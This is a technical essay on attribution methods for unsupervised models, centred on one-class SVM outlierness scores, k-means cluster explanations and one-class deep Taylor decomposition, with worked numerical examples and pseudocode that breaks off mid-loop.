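# Explaining unsupervised models: relevance scores for one-class SVMs and clustering

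## Attribution, and what changes when there are no labels

Attribution methods divide a machine-learning model's output for one data point among that point's features. Researchers developed them mainly for supervised models, which learn from labelled examples such as photographs marked "scooter". Unsupervised models learn from data without labels. They include anomaly detectors, which flag unusual points, and clustering models, which sort points into groups. People often use these models to understand their data, so a bare result like "unusual" or "group 4" is of limited help.

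*Explaining the Predictions of Unsupervised Learning Models* (Montavon, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2022) analyses the records of a wholesaler with 440 customers. Each customer is described by yearly spending in six categories, which are fresh products, milk, groceries, frozen products, detergents and paper, and delicatessen. Customer 339 spent 3 monetary units on fresh products, compared with an average of 12,000, and 15,601 on frozen products, about five times the average. An anomaly detector rated this customer as highly unusual, and a clustering model placed the customer in one of six groups. Attribution aims to identify which features led to each result.

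### The two models

A one-class support vector machine (SVM) learns the region where normal data lie. Platt, Schölkopf and colleagues (1999) set out to find a "simple" region that a new point would fall outside with probability at most ν, a bound fixed in advance, in *Estimating the Support of a High-Dimensional Distribution*. The journal version (Schölkopf, Platt and colleagues, 2001, same title) presents the algorithm as a natural extension of the support vector method to unlabelled data.

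The algorithm first maps every training point $x_i$ to an image $\Phi(x_i)$ in a feature space, usually one with many more dimensions. It then looks for a flat boundary that separates these images from the origin by the widest possible margin. For $n$ training points the problem is

$$\min_{w,\rho,\xi}\ \tfrac12\|w\|^2-\rho+\frac{1}{\nu n}\sum_{i=1}^n \xi_i \quad \text{subject to}\quad \langle w,\Phi(x_i)\rangle\ \ge\ \rho-\xi_i,\quad \xi_i\ge 0.$$

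Here $w$ sets the direction of the boundary, $\rho$ is the threshold, and $\xi_i$ is the amount by which point $i$ falls short of it. With 200 training points and ν = 0.05, for example, νn is 10. Raising the threshold by a small amount δ then lowers the objective by δ but also adds δ/10 for every training point already on the wrong side, so it reduces the objective overall only while fewer than ten points lie there. ν therefore caps the fraction of training points that can be outliers, here at 5%.

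Nobody has to compute Φ. A kernel is a function that takes two points and returns the inner product of their images, which makes it a measure of similarity. The common Gaussian kernel is $\exp(-\|x-x'\|^2/2\sigma^2)$, where the bandwidth σ sets how quickly similarity fades. With σ = 1, two identical points score 1, points at distance 1 score 0.61, and points at distance 3 score 0.011. The optimal $w$ is a weighted sum of training images, and the training points with non-zero weights $\alpha_j$ are the support vectors $u_1,\dots,u_m$. The fitted model then needs only the discriminant

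$$g(x)=\sum_{j=1}^m \alpha_j\,k(\|x-u_j\|),$$

which is large for typical points and small for anomalous ones. The model flags $x$ when $g(x)$ falls below the threshold. For support vectors at 0 and 2 on a line, each with weight 0.5, $g(1)$ is 0.61 and $g(5)$ is 0.006. The detector in the wholesale example, kernel density estimation, is a close relative that averages the kernel over all training points instead of a weighted few.

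K-means clustering is simpler. The user fixes the number of clusters, and the algorithm looks for that many centroids $\mu_k$ so as to minimise

$$\sum_{i=1}^n \min_k \|x_i-\mu_k\|^2,$$

the total squared distance from each point to its nearest centroid. A point $x$ then belongs to cluster $c$ if $\|x-\mu_c\|^2<\|x-\mu_k\|^2$ for every other cluster $k$. The result depends on where the centroids start. For the wholesale data, Montavon, Kauffmann and colleagues trained the model from ten different starts and kept the solution with the lowest objective.

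### Dividing an output among features

On a linear function attribution looks trivial. Let $f(x)=2x_1-x_2+5x_3$ and take the point (3, 1, 0), where $f$ is 5. The three terms of the sum are 6, −1 and 0, and it seems natural to use them as the relevance scores $R_i$ of the three features. They add up to the output, a property called conservation:

$$\sum_i R_i=f(x).$$

Conservation is a weak requirement, since giving every feature an equal share would satisfy it. Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2016) note in *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* that a good decomposition must also meet other criteria.

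Sensitivity analysis, which has no conservation property, scores each feature by the squared slope of the function at the point, $R_i=(\partial f/\partial x_i)^2$. In the example, the scores are 4, 1 and 25, so the third feature gets the highest score although its value is zero. In a photograph of a scooter, Samek and colleagues found high sensitivity on the empty street, because motorbike-like shapes painted there would have raised the "scooter" score. In *Towards Explaining Anomalies*, Kauffmann, Müller and Montavon (2018) point out that, for anomaly detection, the slope of a distance is the same near the data and far away, so the scores do not reflect how anomalous a point is.

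The scores 6, −1 and 0 also depend on the choice of reference point, which here is zero. Measured against the reference point $\tilde x$ = (1, 1, 1), the contributions $w_i(x_i-\tilde x_i)$ are 4, 0 and −5, and the missing third feature now has the largest effect. These add up to −1, which is $f(x)-f(\tilde x)$. A reference point where the function is zero is called a root point, and the contributions then add up to $f(x)$ again. The choice matters for customer 339, whose tiny spending on fresh products can matter only by comparison with someone who buys them.

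For nonlinear functions the methods part ways. Simple Taylor decomposition expands the function around a reference point and keeps only the first-order terms:

$$R_i=\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\Big|_{\tilde x}\,(x_i-\tilde x_i).$$

Whatever sits in the higher-order terms is lost. Integrated gradients, a method of Sundararajan and colleagues, avoids that loss by adding up slopes along the straight line from the reference point to the data point:

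$$R_i=(x_i-\tilde x_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\Big|_{\tilde x+t(x-\tilde x)}\,dt.$$

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides the winnings of a coalition among its players. Features take the place of players, and a feature leaves the coalition when its value reverts to the reference value. Write $v(S)$ for the output when only the features in the set $S$ keep their actual values. With $d$ features, the score of feature $i$ is its average effect on joining, over all orders in which the features could join:

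$$R_i=\sum_{S\not\ni i}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl(v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr).$$

The function $f(x)=x_1^2x_2$ at the point (2, 3), where it equals 12, is enough to separate them.

| Method | Reference point | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity analysis | none | 144 | 16 | 160 |
| Simple Taylor decomposition | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Simple Taylor decomposition | (2, 0) | 0 | 12 | 12 |
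| Integrated gradients | (0, 0) | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| Shapley value | (0, 0) | 6 | 6 | 12 |

The two Taylor rows give completely different scores, although both use legitimate root points. The Shapley value splits the output evenly because neither feature contributes anything without the other. Integrated gradients gives $x_1$ twice as much as $x_2$ because $x_1$ is squared. The methods hold different things fixed, so their answers can differ without any of them being a mistake.

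The methods also differ in how much computation they require. Montavon, Kauffmann and colleagues estimate that integrated gradients requires between ten and a hundred evaluations of the function. The exact Shapley value requires one evaluation for every subset of features, which is 64 for the six spending categories but about 10<sup>236</sup> for an image of 28 by 28 pixels.

### Passing relevance back through a network

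Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) gets by with a single forward and backward pass, provided that the model is a neural network. It starts with the output and hands it back layer by layer. If neuron $k$ holds relevance $R_k$, then neuron $j$ in the layer below receives

$$R_{j\leftarrow k}=\frac{z_{jk}}{\sum_{j} z_{jk}}\,R_k,\qquad R_j=\sum_k R_{j\leftarrow k},$$

where $z_{jk}$ stands for the contribution of $j$ to the activation of $k$, in the simplest case activation times weight. The fractions add up to one, so each step conserves the total. As *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models* (2021) explains, this holds if the network has no bias terms (constants added at a neuron) or if the rule leaves them out.

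Consider a network with inputs $x_1=1$ and $x_2=2$ and two hidden neurons, $h_1=\max(0,x_1+x_2)=3$ and $h_2=\max(0,3x_1-x_2)=1$. The output is $2h_1+h_2=7$. Going backwards, $h_1$ receives a relevance of 6 and $h_2$ receives 1. The inputs contribute to $h_1$ in the ratio 1 to 2, so $x_1$ gets 2 of the 6 and $x_2$ gets 4. Their contributions to $h_2$ are 3 and −2, so its relevance of 1 splits into 3 for $x_1$ and −2 for $x_2$. The final scores are 5 for $x_1$ and 2 for $x_2$.

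Other rules treat the negative contribution differently. The z⁺ rule ignores negative weights, so the whole unit at $h_2$ goes to $x_1$, and the final scores become 3 and 4. Changing only the rule has reversed the order of the two features. LRP-γ lies between the two rules and favours positive weights by a factor γ that the user sets: $z_{jk}=a_j(w_{jk}+\gamma w_{jk}^+)$, where $a_j$ is the activation and $w_{jk}^+$ the positive part of the weight. According to *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models*, larger values of γ bring the scores of deep networks closer to Shapley values in practice. In the toy network, the scores match the Shapley values of 4 and 3 exactly at γ = 1/3, and larger values of γ overshoot.

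Where should such rules come from, if not from taste? Deep Taylor decomposition, which Montavon, Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced in *Explaining nonlinear classification decisions with deep Taylor decomposition*, derives them. It applies a Taylor expansion to each neuron separately instead of to the whole function:

$$R_{i\leftarrow j}=\frac{\partial R_j}{\partial x_i}\Big|_{\tilde x}\,(x_i-\tilde x_i).$$

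Each neuron gets its own reference point. For neurons of the type $\max(0,\cdot)$, one finds it by reducing the inputs that contribute positively until the neuron is almost inactive. At $h_2$, that means lowering $x_1$ from 1 to 2/3 while $x_2$ stays at 2. Multiplying the slope of 3 by the change of 1/3 gives $x_1$ the full unit of relevance and $x_2$ none, which is the z⁺ rule. The derivation assumes that a neuron's relevance is its activation times a roughly constant factor, which is an approximation in the lower layers. A different type of neuron needs a new derivation. Samek and colleagues concede that no single LRP rule works equally well for all models.

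### Choosing the quantity to explain

All of these methods start from a number $f(x)$. A classifier supplies one, such as its output for the class "scooter", and the user can ask what raised it. The discriminant $g$ of a one-class SVM shows which of two points is more anomalous but, as Kauffmann, Müller and Montavon stress, does not measure how anomalous either is. Any increasing or decreasing function of $g$ would carry the same ranking information, but the choice of function would change the attributions.

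Suppose a model has one support vector, at the origin, with weight 1 and σ = 1, and the new point is (2, 4). We could explain the squared distance from the support vector, 20, which splits into 4 and 16, so the second feature gets 80%. We could instead explain the loss of similarity, $1-g(x)$, which is very nearly 1. Its Shapley values, with the support vector as reference point, are 0.43 and 0.57. These are almost equal because either feature alone would remove most of the similarity. Both quantities rank all possible points in the same order, and every threshold on one corresponds to a threshold on the other. The trained detector gives no reason to prefer either, which is why Kauffmann, Müller and Montavon define a separate outlierness score before they explain anything.

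Clustering raises the same problem in another form. An assignment such as "cluster 4" has no magnitude. The distance to the cluster's centroid does, but it shrinks as membership becomes clearer and doesn't account for competing clusters. Kauffmann, Esders and colleagues (2019), in *From Clustering to Cluster Explanations via Neural Networks*, instead explain a membership score, which measures how much better a point fits its assigned cluster than the nearest competing one.

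The choice changes the explanation for customer 339. When Montavon, Kauffmann and colleagues explained the customer's cluster membership, nearly all the evidence came from low spending on fresh products. When they explained the outlierness, frozen products contributed most, and fresh products surprisingly little. These results are consistent because members of the cluster spend only 616 units on fresh products on average, so buying hardly any is normal within the group, while spending 15,601 on frozen goods is not. They suggest that the cluster may consist of small retailers without much refrigeration, though that seems at odds with this customer's high spending on frozen goods.

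Without labels, there is also no reference for which features should matter. Anyone can check whether the relevance for "scooter" falls on the scooter, but not whether relevance is correctly assigned for a spending pattern that nobody had named before the model grouped it. A surprising explanation may equally be a discovery about the data, a defect of the model or an artefact of the attribution method.

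A more technical obstacle is that many unsupervised models are not neural networks. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020) describes a field that includes neural networks and models built on kernels, centroids or probabilities, and notes that this variety makes it difficult to compare their strategies consistently. One could train a neural network to imitate such a model, then explain that network. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) describes an alternative called neuralization, which rewrites certain trained models as equivalent neural networks without retraining.

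### From cloud monitoring to language models

An early attempt came from computer security. Schwenk and Bach (2014), in *Detecting Behavioral and Structural Anomalies in MediaCloud Applications*, monitored the software components of a video-streaming platform by Alcatel-Lucent. They logged processor time and the number and size of messages sent and received. Only data from normal operation were available, so they trained one-class models, and they wanted an analyst to see where an anomaly was located as well as that it existed. Their decomposition, as Kauffmann, Müller and Montavon describe it, works for kernels that are sums over features. For such a kernel, $k(x,u)=\sum_i k_i(x_i,u_i)$, one can reorder the discriminant into one subtotal per feature:

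$$g(x)=\sum_i\Bigl(\sum_j \alpha_j\,k_i(x_i,u_{j,i})\Bigr).$$

The Gaussian kernel is a product over features, so it cannot be written as a sum of per-feature terms, although Schwenk and Bach themselves used it in their detector for unusual component behaviour.

Bach was also first author on the 2015 paper that introduced LRP, and deep Taylor decomposition followed soon after. In 2018 Kauffmann, Müller and Montavon extended this work to one-class SVMs, covering Gaussian and other distance-based kernels. *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) generalised the approach to a broader family of detectors. For clustering, Kauffmann, Esders and colleagues released their paper in June 2019 and revised it in December 2021. They call their two-step procedure NEON, short for neuralization and propagation, and describe it as the first systematic attempt to explain cluster assignments by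 input features. The 2022 chapter with the wholesale data reviews both lines of work and adds a way to explain why a point counts as normal. By 2024 Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues had applied such tools to unsupervised learning more widely, including the representations inside foundation models. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, they reported that correct predictions for the wrong reasons are widespread in unsupervised learning.

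Researchers have meanwhile extended LRP to transformers, the architecture behind current language models. *CRANE* (2026) uses it to estimate how much individual neurons contribute when a multilingual model works in a given language. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) computes relevance scores for tokens, the units of a model's input, as part of a method for reducing invented content. Both use rules for transformers that Achtibat and colleagues published in 2024, and both still rely on conservation from layer to layer. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) aims to reduce the work of writing rules for each new architecture. Its method, DynamicLRP, passes relevance backwards, one operation at a time, through the graph of operations that standard software already records for computing gradients.

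## Measuring how anomalous or how typical a point is

The discriminant $g(x)$ ranks points well enough for detection, but it fails as a measure of anomaly for the strongest outliers, which matter most. With a Gaussian kernel, σ = 1 and one support vector of weight 1 at the origin, $g$ drops from 0.011 at distance 3 to 0.000000015 at distance 6. From distance 6 to distance 12, $g$ can fall by at most another 0.000000015, although the point moves twice as far as it did from 3 to 6. An attribution of $g$, or of $1-g$, would therefore hardly differ between the points at distances 6 and 12.

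Many detectors have this problem. Kriegel, Kröger and colleagues, in *Interpreting and Unifying Outlier Scores*, trace it to how detectors are evaluated. Researchers usually check whether the true outliers rank first, so few ask what a given score means. Röchner, Marques and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Statistical Scaling of Outlier Scores*, still describe the scores as often not comparable.

### Two definitions

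Kauffmann, Müller and Montavon set separate conditions for the two quantities. A measure of inlierness $i$ has a ceiling and vanishes far away:

$$0\le i(x)\le u,\qquad \lim_{t\to\infty} i(tx)=0.$$

A measure of outlierness $o$ is never negative and grows like a power of the distance:

$$o(x)\ge 0,\qquad \lim_{t\to\infty}\frac{o(tx)}{\|tx\|^q}=c\quad\text{for some } q\ge 1,\ c>0.$$

The factor $t$ moves the point outwards from the origin. With the kernels considered here, $g$ satisfies the first definition unchanged. The distance to the mean satisfies the second definition, but the loss of similarity $1-g$ does not, because it is bounded and so tends to zero when divided by a growing distance.

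To turn $g$ into a measure of outlierness, one has to undo the kernel. Exponential kernels have the form $\exp(-\|x-x'\|^q/(q\sigma^q))$, which is the Gaussian kernel for $q=2$ and the Laplacian for $q=1$. With a single support vector of weight 1, the negative logarithm returns the distance term, $-\log g(x)=\|x-u\|^q/(q\sigma^q)$. With several support vectors it becomes

$$o(x)=-\log g(x)=-\log\sum_{j=1}^m e^{-h_j},\qquad h_j=-\log\alpha_j+\frac{\|x-u_j\|^q}{q\sigma^q}.$$

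The sum is at least as large as its largest term and at most $m$ times as large, so $o(x)$ lies between $\min_j h_j-\log m$ and $\min_j h_j$. The score is thus a soft minimum over distances, in which a support vector with a small weight counts as further away. As $t$ grows, the distances from $tx$ to the support vectors become nearly equal in relative terms, and $o(tx)/\|tx\|^q$ approaches the positive constant $1/(q\sigma^q)$. If the weights sum to 1, the score cannot be negative, because the kernel never exceeds 1 and so $g$ doesn't either.

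The t-Student kernel, $1/(a+\|x-x'\|^q)$ with $a>0$, fades far more slowly. Its negative logarithm would grow only like the logarithm of the distance, which is too slow for the definition. Here the reciprocal does the job:

$$o(x)=\frac{m}{g(x)}=\frac{m}{\sum_j 1/h_j},\qquad h_j=\frac{a+\|x-u_j\|^q}{\alpha_j}.$$

This is the harmonic mean of the $h_j$. It lies between the smallest $h_j$ and $m$ times the smallest, so it is also a soft minimum. In *From Clustering to Cluster Explanations via Neural Networks*, Kauffmann, Esders and colleagues give a general method, applying the inverse of the kernel function to the inlierness. For the t-Student kernel, this gives $1/g(x)-a$, which is the same score up to a factor and an offset.

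The table uses support vectors at 0 and 2 on a line, each with weight 0.5, with σ = 1, $a=1$ and $q=2$.

| Point | Gaussian $g$ | $-\log g$ | t-Student $g$ | $2/g$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 4 |
| 5 | 0.0056 | 5.2 | 0.069 | 29 |
| 10 | 6 × 10<sup>−15</sup> | 32.7 | 0.013 | 158 |
| 20 | 2 × 10<sup>−71</sup> | 162.7 | 0.0028 | 718 |

Both scores keep growing where $g$ has flattened out, but they can only be compared within one model. For example, halving σ roughly quadruples the Gaussian score of a distant point. There is also no built-in way to convert a score such as 5.2 into a probability. Que and Lin point out in *One-class SVM Probabilistic Outputs* that the one-class SVM does not produce probabilities, and that the usual method for adding them to an SVM requires labels.

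The growth condition also allows different measures, because it concerns only the behaviour at infinity. Distance and squared distance both satisfy it, but in the earlier example of the point (2, 4), the second feature's Shapley share is 72% for distance and 80% for squared distance. The definition does rule out the near-even split that came from the loss of similarity. Kauffmann, Müller and Montavon acknowledge that several measures may qualify and choose the simplest.

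### Any match, or no match at all

The definitions rest on an argument that typical and anomalous points need differently built models. In object recognition, an aeroplane detector compares an image with many templates and decides "aeroplane" if any of them matches, which amounts to taking the maximum over similarities. A further premise is that normality works the same way, so a point is an inlier if it resembles one known normal case, however little it resembles the rest. An anomaly detector cannot use this design, because it would need a template for everything that is not normal. There are about 10<sup>236</sup> black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels, and hardly any of them show an aeroplane. The detector must therefore classify a point as anomalous when no normal template matches. This amounts to taking the minimum over distances, which is large only if every distance is large.

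The premises support using a minimum better than they support using distances. "All fail" is the negation of "any matches", and a minimum over $1-k(\|x-u_j\|)$, which is bounded, expresses it just as well. The distances follow from the requirement that outlierness keep growing. Someone who rejects that requirement, perhaps because readings of 1,000 and 2,000 from a broken sensor are equally impossible, can accept the whole argument about templates and still prefer a bounded score.

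The same structure applies to other detectors. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* and *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* rewrite kernel density estimation as a soft minimum over distances to the training points. An autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input, also fits this structure. Its only template is its reconstruction of the point, so it doesn't need a minimum.

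### Explaining a typical point by its support vectors

For inlierness, the equivalent network has a layer of weighted similarities $s_j=\alpha_j k(\|x-u_j\|)$ and an output that adds them up, the sum acting as a soft maximum. A Taylor expansion of the output needs a root point. Since no similarity can be negative, the sum is zero only when every $s_j$ is zero, which leaves a single choice. The expansion of a sum has no higher-order terms, and the relevance score of support vector $j$ is

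$$R_j=\alpha_j\,k(\|x-u_j\|).$$

These scores add up to $g(x)$ exactly. The explanation has the form "this point is normal because it resembles these training examples".

Kauffmann, Müller and Montavon use a model with one support vector $u$ to explain why inlierness is not attributed to input features. The most typical point is $u$ itself, and similarity falls off equally in every direction from there, so no feature deserves more credit than another. All the differences $x_i-u_i$ are zero at $u$, even though inlierness is at its maximum. Away from $u$, the features differ only in how much each reduces the similarity, and that is already an explanation of outlierness.

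For an anomaly, by contrast, features are more informative than support vectors. A point at 100 is at distances 100 and 98 from support vectors at 0 and 2, and it hardly matters to a reader which is nearer. The reader learns more from how far away the point lies and in which direction, so outlierness has to be propagated on to the features. This is a claim about what people learn from an explanation, although in the Gaussian model the nearer support vector supplies practically all of $g(100)$.

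The support vectors that explain a point's normality can be poor examples of normal points. An example in the documentation of scikit-learn, a Python library for machine learning, fits a one-class SVM to five points at 0, 0.44, 0.45, 0.46 and 1, and the model classifies the first and last as outliers. Weights of 0.4 on the point 0, 0.2 on 0.44 and 0.4 on 1 reproduce the printed scores, up to a common factor. With these weights, the relevance scores for the inlier at 0.45 are 0.33 for the point 0, 0.20 for 0.44 and 0.30 for 1. Three quarters of its normality comes from the two outliers, and the smallest share comes from its close neighbour at 0.44.

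This follows from the optimisation problem, which gives non-zero weight only to training points on or outside the boundary. These support vectors are therefore poor candidates for typical examples. The kernel in the five-point model is also wide compared with the data. With a much narrower kernel, the points at 0 and 1 would contribute almost nothing at 0.45. Kernel density estimation avoids the problem more thoroughly, because every training point serves as a template with equal weight.

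### A covariance learned from the data

The second definition has a surprising casualty. Fit a Gaussian distribution with mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$ to the data, and its negative log-likelihood is, up to a constant, half of

$$\mathrm{MD}^2(x)=(x-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu),$$

the squared Mahalanobis distance. It measures deviations relative to how much, and in which combinations, the data normally vary. Kriegel and colleagues call it a classical measure of outlierness. Kauffmann, Müller and Montavon exclude it on the ground that a learned covariance overrides the natural metric of the input space, on which the decision should rest. An isotropic Gaussian, with the same variance in every direction, is acceptable to them.

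The ratio $\mathrm{MD}^2(tx)/\|tx\|^2$ approaches a positive limit, but the limit depends on the direction of $x$. The definition therefore excludes the Mahalanobis distance only if $c$ must be the same in all directions, which its wording does not specify.

The reason for the exclusion is partly convincing for images. If a pixel is almost always black in the training data, its learned variance is close to zero, and a slight change there can outweigh a large one elsewhere. An experiment with digits in two-panel images depends on this effect. The SVM can follow the shape of the data without a learned metric. Suppose two features have variance 1 and correlation 0.8. The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) have equal Euclidean distances from the mean, but their squared Mahalanobis distances are 4.4 and 40. An SVM with support vectors spread along the edge of the elongated cloud would also give the second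 point a higher anomaly score, because that point is far from all of them. This works only if the kernel is narrow enough to capture the shape. Que and Lin show that with a very wide Gaussian kernel, the decision value is close to a constant minus a multiple of the squared distance to the mean.

When features have different units, it is unclear which metric is natural. Schwenk and Bach's monitoring data combined processor time with message counts, and switching from seconds to milliseconds would multiply the squared difference in time by a million. Most users would standardise such features first. Dividing each feature by its standard deviation already amounts to learning a diagonal covariance, applied before the model instead of inside it. *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection*, a later paper by the same group, also uses a form of the excluded metric, a Mahalanobis-type distance in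 feature space. The score of its deep one-class model is a squared norm after a whitening transformation, a linear map that evens out the variance of the network's features.

Nor is the distance hard to explain. Mayrhofer and Filzmoser (2022), in *Multivariate outlier explanations using Shapley values and Mahalanobis distances*, split it exactly among single variables at low computational cost. With the mean as reference point and $\omega_{jk}$ for the entries of $\Sigma^{-1}$, the score of variable $k$ is

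$$\phi_k=(x_k-\mu_k)\sum_j \omega_{jk}(x_j-\mu_j),$$

and *Robust covariance estimation and explainable outlier detection for matrix-valued data* (2024) restates the property that the scores sum to $\mathrm{MD}^2$. In the correlated example with mean zero, the point (2, 1) has a squared distance of 5, made up of 6.7 for the first variable and −1.7 for the second. The second score is negative because a raised second value is what one expects when the first is at 2. A sum of squared differences from the mean would give 4 and 1 and miss this. The exclusion is best read as a choice of metric that suits pixels. It is not a condition that every explainable anomaly score has to meet.

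### The missing threshold

The detector flags $x$ when $g(x)<\rho$, but the outlierness $-\log g(x)$ does not include ρ. scikit-learn also keeps the two separate, computing the decision value as the raw score minus an offset. An explanation of $-\log g(x)$ therefore accounts for how anomalous a point is, but not for why it crossed the threshold. In the five-point model, the flagged point at 0 has an outlierness of 0.34 and a point exactly on the boundary has 0.20, so more than half of the outlierness that the explanation divides up would be present even at a point that is not flagged.

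One could explain the excess instead,

$$\max\bigl(0,\ \log\rho-\log g(x)\bigr),$$

which is zero for every accepted point and grows at the same rate far away. It satisfies the definition of outlierness too, so leaving ρ out is a decision of the authors and does not follow from their axioms. The excess has a cost, because its natural reference points lie on the boundary. There are many of them, and the attribution would depend on which one the user picked. The simpler score makes sense for an analyst who wants to know what is odd about a point. For an operator asking what would have kept the alarm silent, it answers the wrong question.

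### When software rescales the weights

The proof that $-\log g$ is never negative assumes that the weights sum to 1. In *LIBSVM*, the manual of a widely used SVM library, Chang and Lin state the problem in that form but solve a scaled version, in which the weights lie between 0 and 1 and sum to νn. This makes the stored discriminant νn times larger and lowers its negative logarithm by log(νn). With 200 training points and ν = 0.05, every score is 2.3 lower.

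The score can be negative, even for anomalies. The raw values in scikit-learn's five-point example range from 1.73 to 2.06. They all exceed 1, so $-\log g$ is negative for every point, including the two flagged points, which score −0.58 and −0.55. The default ν is 0.5, according to scikit-learn's *scikits.learn.svm.OneClassSVM*, so νn is 2.5. Dividing the raw values by 2.5 before taking the logarithm gives positive scores of 0.34 and 0.37 for the flagged points and 0.20 for the other three.

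Rescaling preserves the ranking and the growth at infinity, so the mistake is easy to overlook. But it breaks the attribution, because a method that conserves the score would have to distribute a negative total for a point the model has flagged. Anyone applying the formula to a LIBSVM model should first divide the weights by their sum. The t-Student score is safer, because rescaling only divides $m/g$ by νn, which cannot change its sign.

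Another fix is the logarithmic inversion $-\log(g(x)/g_{\max})$, which Kriegel and colleagues propose for scores with little contrast. Here $g_{\max}$ is the largest value of $g$, and dividing by it cancels any common factor in the weights. With the largest observed value as $g_{\max}$, the flagged points score 0.14 and 0.17 and the rest less than 0.001. This also meets Kriegel and colleagues' requirement that inliers score near zero, which Kauffmann, Müller and Montavon do not impose. A new point more typical than any training point would still get a slightly negative score, unless $g_{\max}$ is the true maximum of $g$.

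## From the outlier score to the input features

The score $-\log g(x)$ describes a point as a whole. The model computes it in two stages, first a distance to each support vector and then a soft minimum over these distances. Attribution goes through the same stages in reverse. Kauffmann, Müller and Montavon treat the stages as the layers of a neural network and call the procedure one-class deep Taylor decomposition. It needs only the support vectors, their weights and the bandwidth, so it works without retraining the SVM or keeping the rest of the training data.

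### From the score to the support vectors

For the Gaussian kernel, the first layer computes the terms $h_j=-\log\alpha_j+\|x-u_j\|^2/(2\sigma^2)$ from the previous section, which act as effective distances. The second layer takes their soft minimum, $o=-\log\sum_j e^{-h_j}$.

A Taylor expansion of $o$ needs a root point, which here means a set of effective distances that makes $o$ zero. Subtracting the same amount from every $h_j$ lowers $o$ by exactly that amount, so $\tilde h_j=h_j-o$ is a root point. The slope of $o$ with respect to $h_j$ is

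$$p_j=\frac{e^{-h_j}}{\sum_{j'}e^{-h_{j'}}},$$

and it stays constant along the path from $h$ to $\tilde h$, because the common shift cancels. The expansion is therefore exact:

$$R_j=p_j\,(h_j-\tilde h_j)=p_j\,o.$$

The shares $p_j$ sum to 1, so the relevance scores sum to $o$. The support vector with the smallest effective distance gets the largest share, so this is a min-take-most rule. If a simpler rule gave the whole score to the nearest support vector, the explanation would jump whenever a small change in the point made a different one nearest.

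The share $p_j$ also equals $\alpha_jk(\|x-u_j\|)/g(x)$, the support vector's share of the inlierness. Each support vector therefore accounts for the same proportion of how typical a point is and of how anomalous it is. The largest $R_j$ belongs to the training example that the point resembles most, so a large score does not mean that the example makes the point anomalous. At this stage, the scores only determine the weight of each support vector as a reference point to measure from.

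### From the support vectors to the features

The next step requires $R_j$ as a function of the input. Since $o=h_j+\log p_j$, we can write

$$R_j=p_j\frac{\|x-u_j\|^2}{2\sigma^2}+D_j,\qquad D_j=p_j\log\frac{p_j}{\alpha_j}.$$

The shares depend on $x$ too, but the method treats them as constants. Kauffmann, Müller and Montavon give two reasons. When one support vector dominates, its share stays close to 1. The shares also stay the same when all effective distances change by the same amount, which happens on the path to the root point. With the shares fixed, $R_j$ is a squared distance times a constant, plus another constant.

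Integrated gradients along the line from the support vector to the point then divide the distance term among the features in proportion to $(x_i-u_{j,i})^2$. What happens to $D_j$ depends on its sign. If it is negative, $R_j$ reaches zero somewhere between the support vector and the point, and starting there distributes all of $R_j$. If it is positive, $R_j$ still equals $D_j$ at the support vector itself, where every difference is zero. That amount has no direction, so no feature receives it. A single formula covers both cases:

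$$R_i=\sum_{j=1}^m \frac{(x_i-u_{j,i})^2}{\|x-u_j\|^2}\;p_j\min\Bigl(o,\frac{\|x-u_j\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\Bigr).$$

With support vectors at (0, 0) and (2, 0), each weighted 0.5, and σ = 1, the point (2, 3) has an outlierness of 5.066.

| Quantity | Support vector (0, 0) | Support vector (2, 0) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared distance | 13 | 9 | |
| Effective distance $h_j$ | 7.193 | 5.193 | |
| Share $p_j$ | 0.119 | 0.881 | 1 |
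| Relevance $R_j$ | 0.604 | 4.462 | 5.066 |
| Passed to feature 1 | 0.186 | 0 | 0.186 |
| Passed to feature 2 | 0.418 | 3.964 | 4.382 |
| Passed to no feature | 0 | 0.499 | 0.499 |

Relevance is conserved at the support vectors but not at the inputs. This is because the root point of the first step sets the effective distance of the second support vector, $h_2$, to 5.193 − 5.066 = 0.127. No input can produce that value, since $h_2$ never falls below $-\log 0.5$ = 0.693, even at the support vector. The difference between the two values is 0.566, and multiplying it by the share of 0.881 gives the 0.499 of relevance missing at the inputs.

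The unassigned amount hardly matters for strong outliers. At (2, 10), it is still 0.499, but the score is 50.6. At (2, 0), which is on a support vector, the unassigned amount makes up 88% of a score of 0.566. Larger models can leave more unassigned. With 100 equally weighted support vectors and a very narrow kernel, a point on a support vector scores log 100, or 4.6, and none of that score goes to its features.

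The second feature's relevance can be checked exactly in this example. Both support vectors have a second coordinate of zero, so the score is $x_2^2/2$ plus a function of $x_1$ alone. Measured from zero, the second feature contributes exactly 4.5, and the method's 4.382 comes close. The first feature is harder to judge. Its part of the score is 0.566 at $x_1=2$ and has its minimum, 0.5, at $x_1=1$. Moving the first feature to this most typical value would lower the score by only 0.066, but the method assigns it a relevance of 0.186. At the point (1, 3), the first feature already has its most typical value and still receives 0.5. This happens because the method measures relevance from the support vectors, which lie at the edge of the data or outside it, rather than from the most typical point, so an ordinary value in the middle of the data can still receive some relevance.

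### Pseudocode and the t-Student kernel

The whole computation is short. The weights must sum to 1, so a model from LIBSVM or scikit-learn needs the rescaling described earlier.

```
input: point x, support vectors u_1..u_m, weights alpha_j, bandwidth sigma

for each support vector j:
    d_j = ||x - u_j||^2 / (2 * sigma^2)
    h_j = d_j - log(alpha_j)

o = -log(sum over j of exp(-h_j))

for each support vector j:
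    p_j = exp(o - h_j)
    r_j = p_j * min(o, d_j)

for each feature i:
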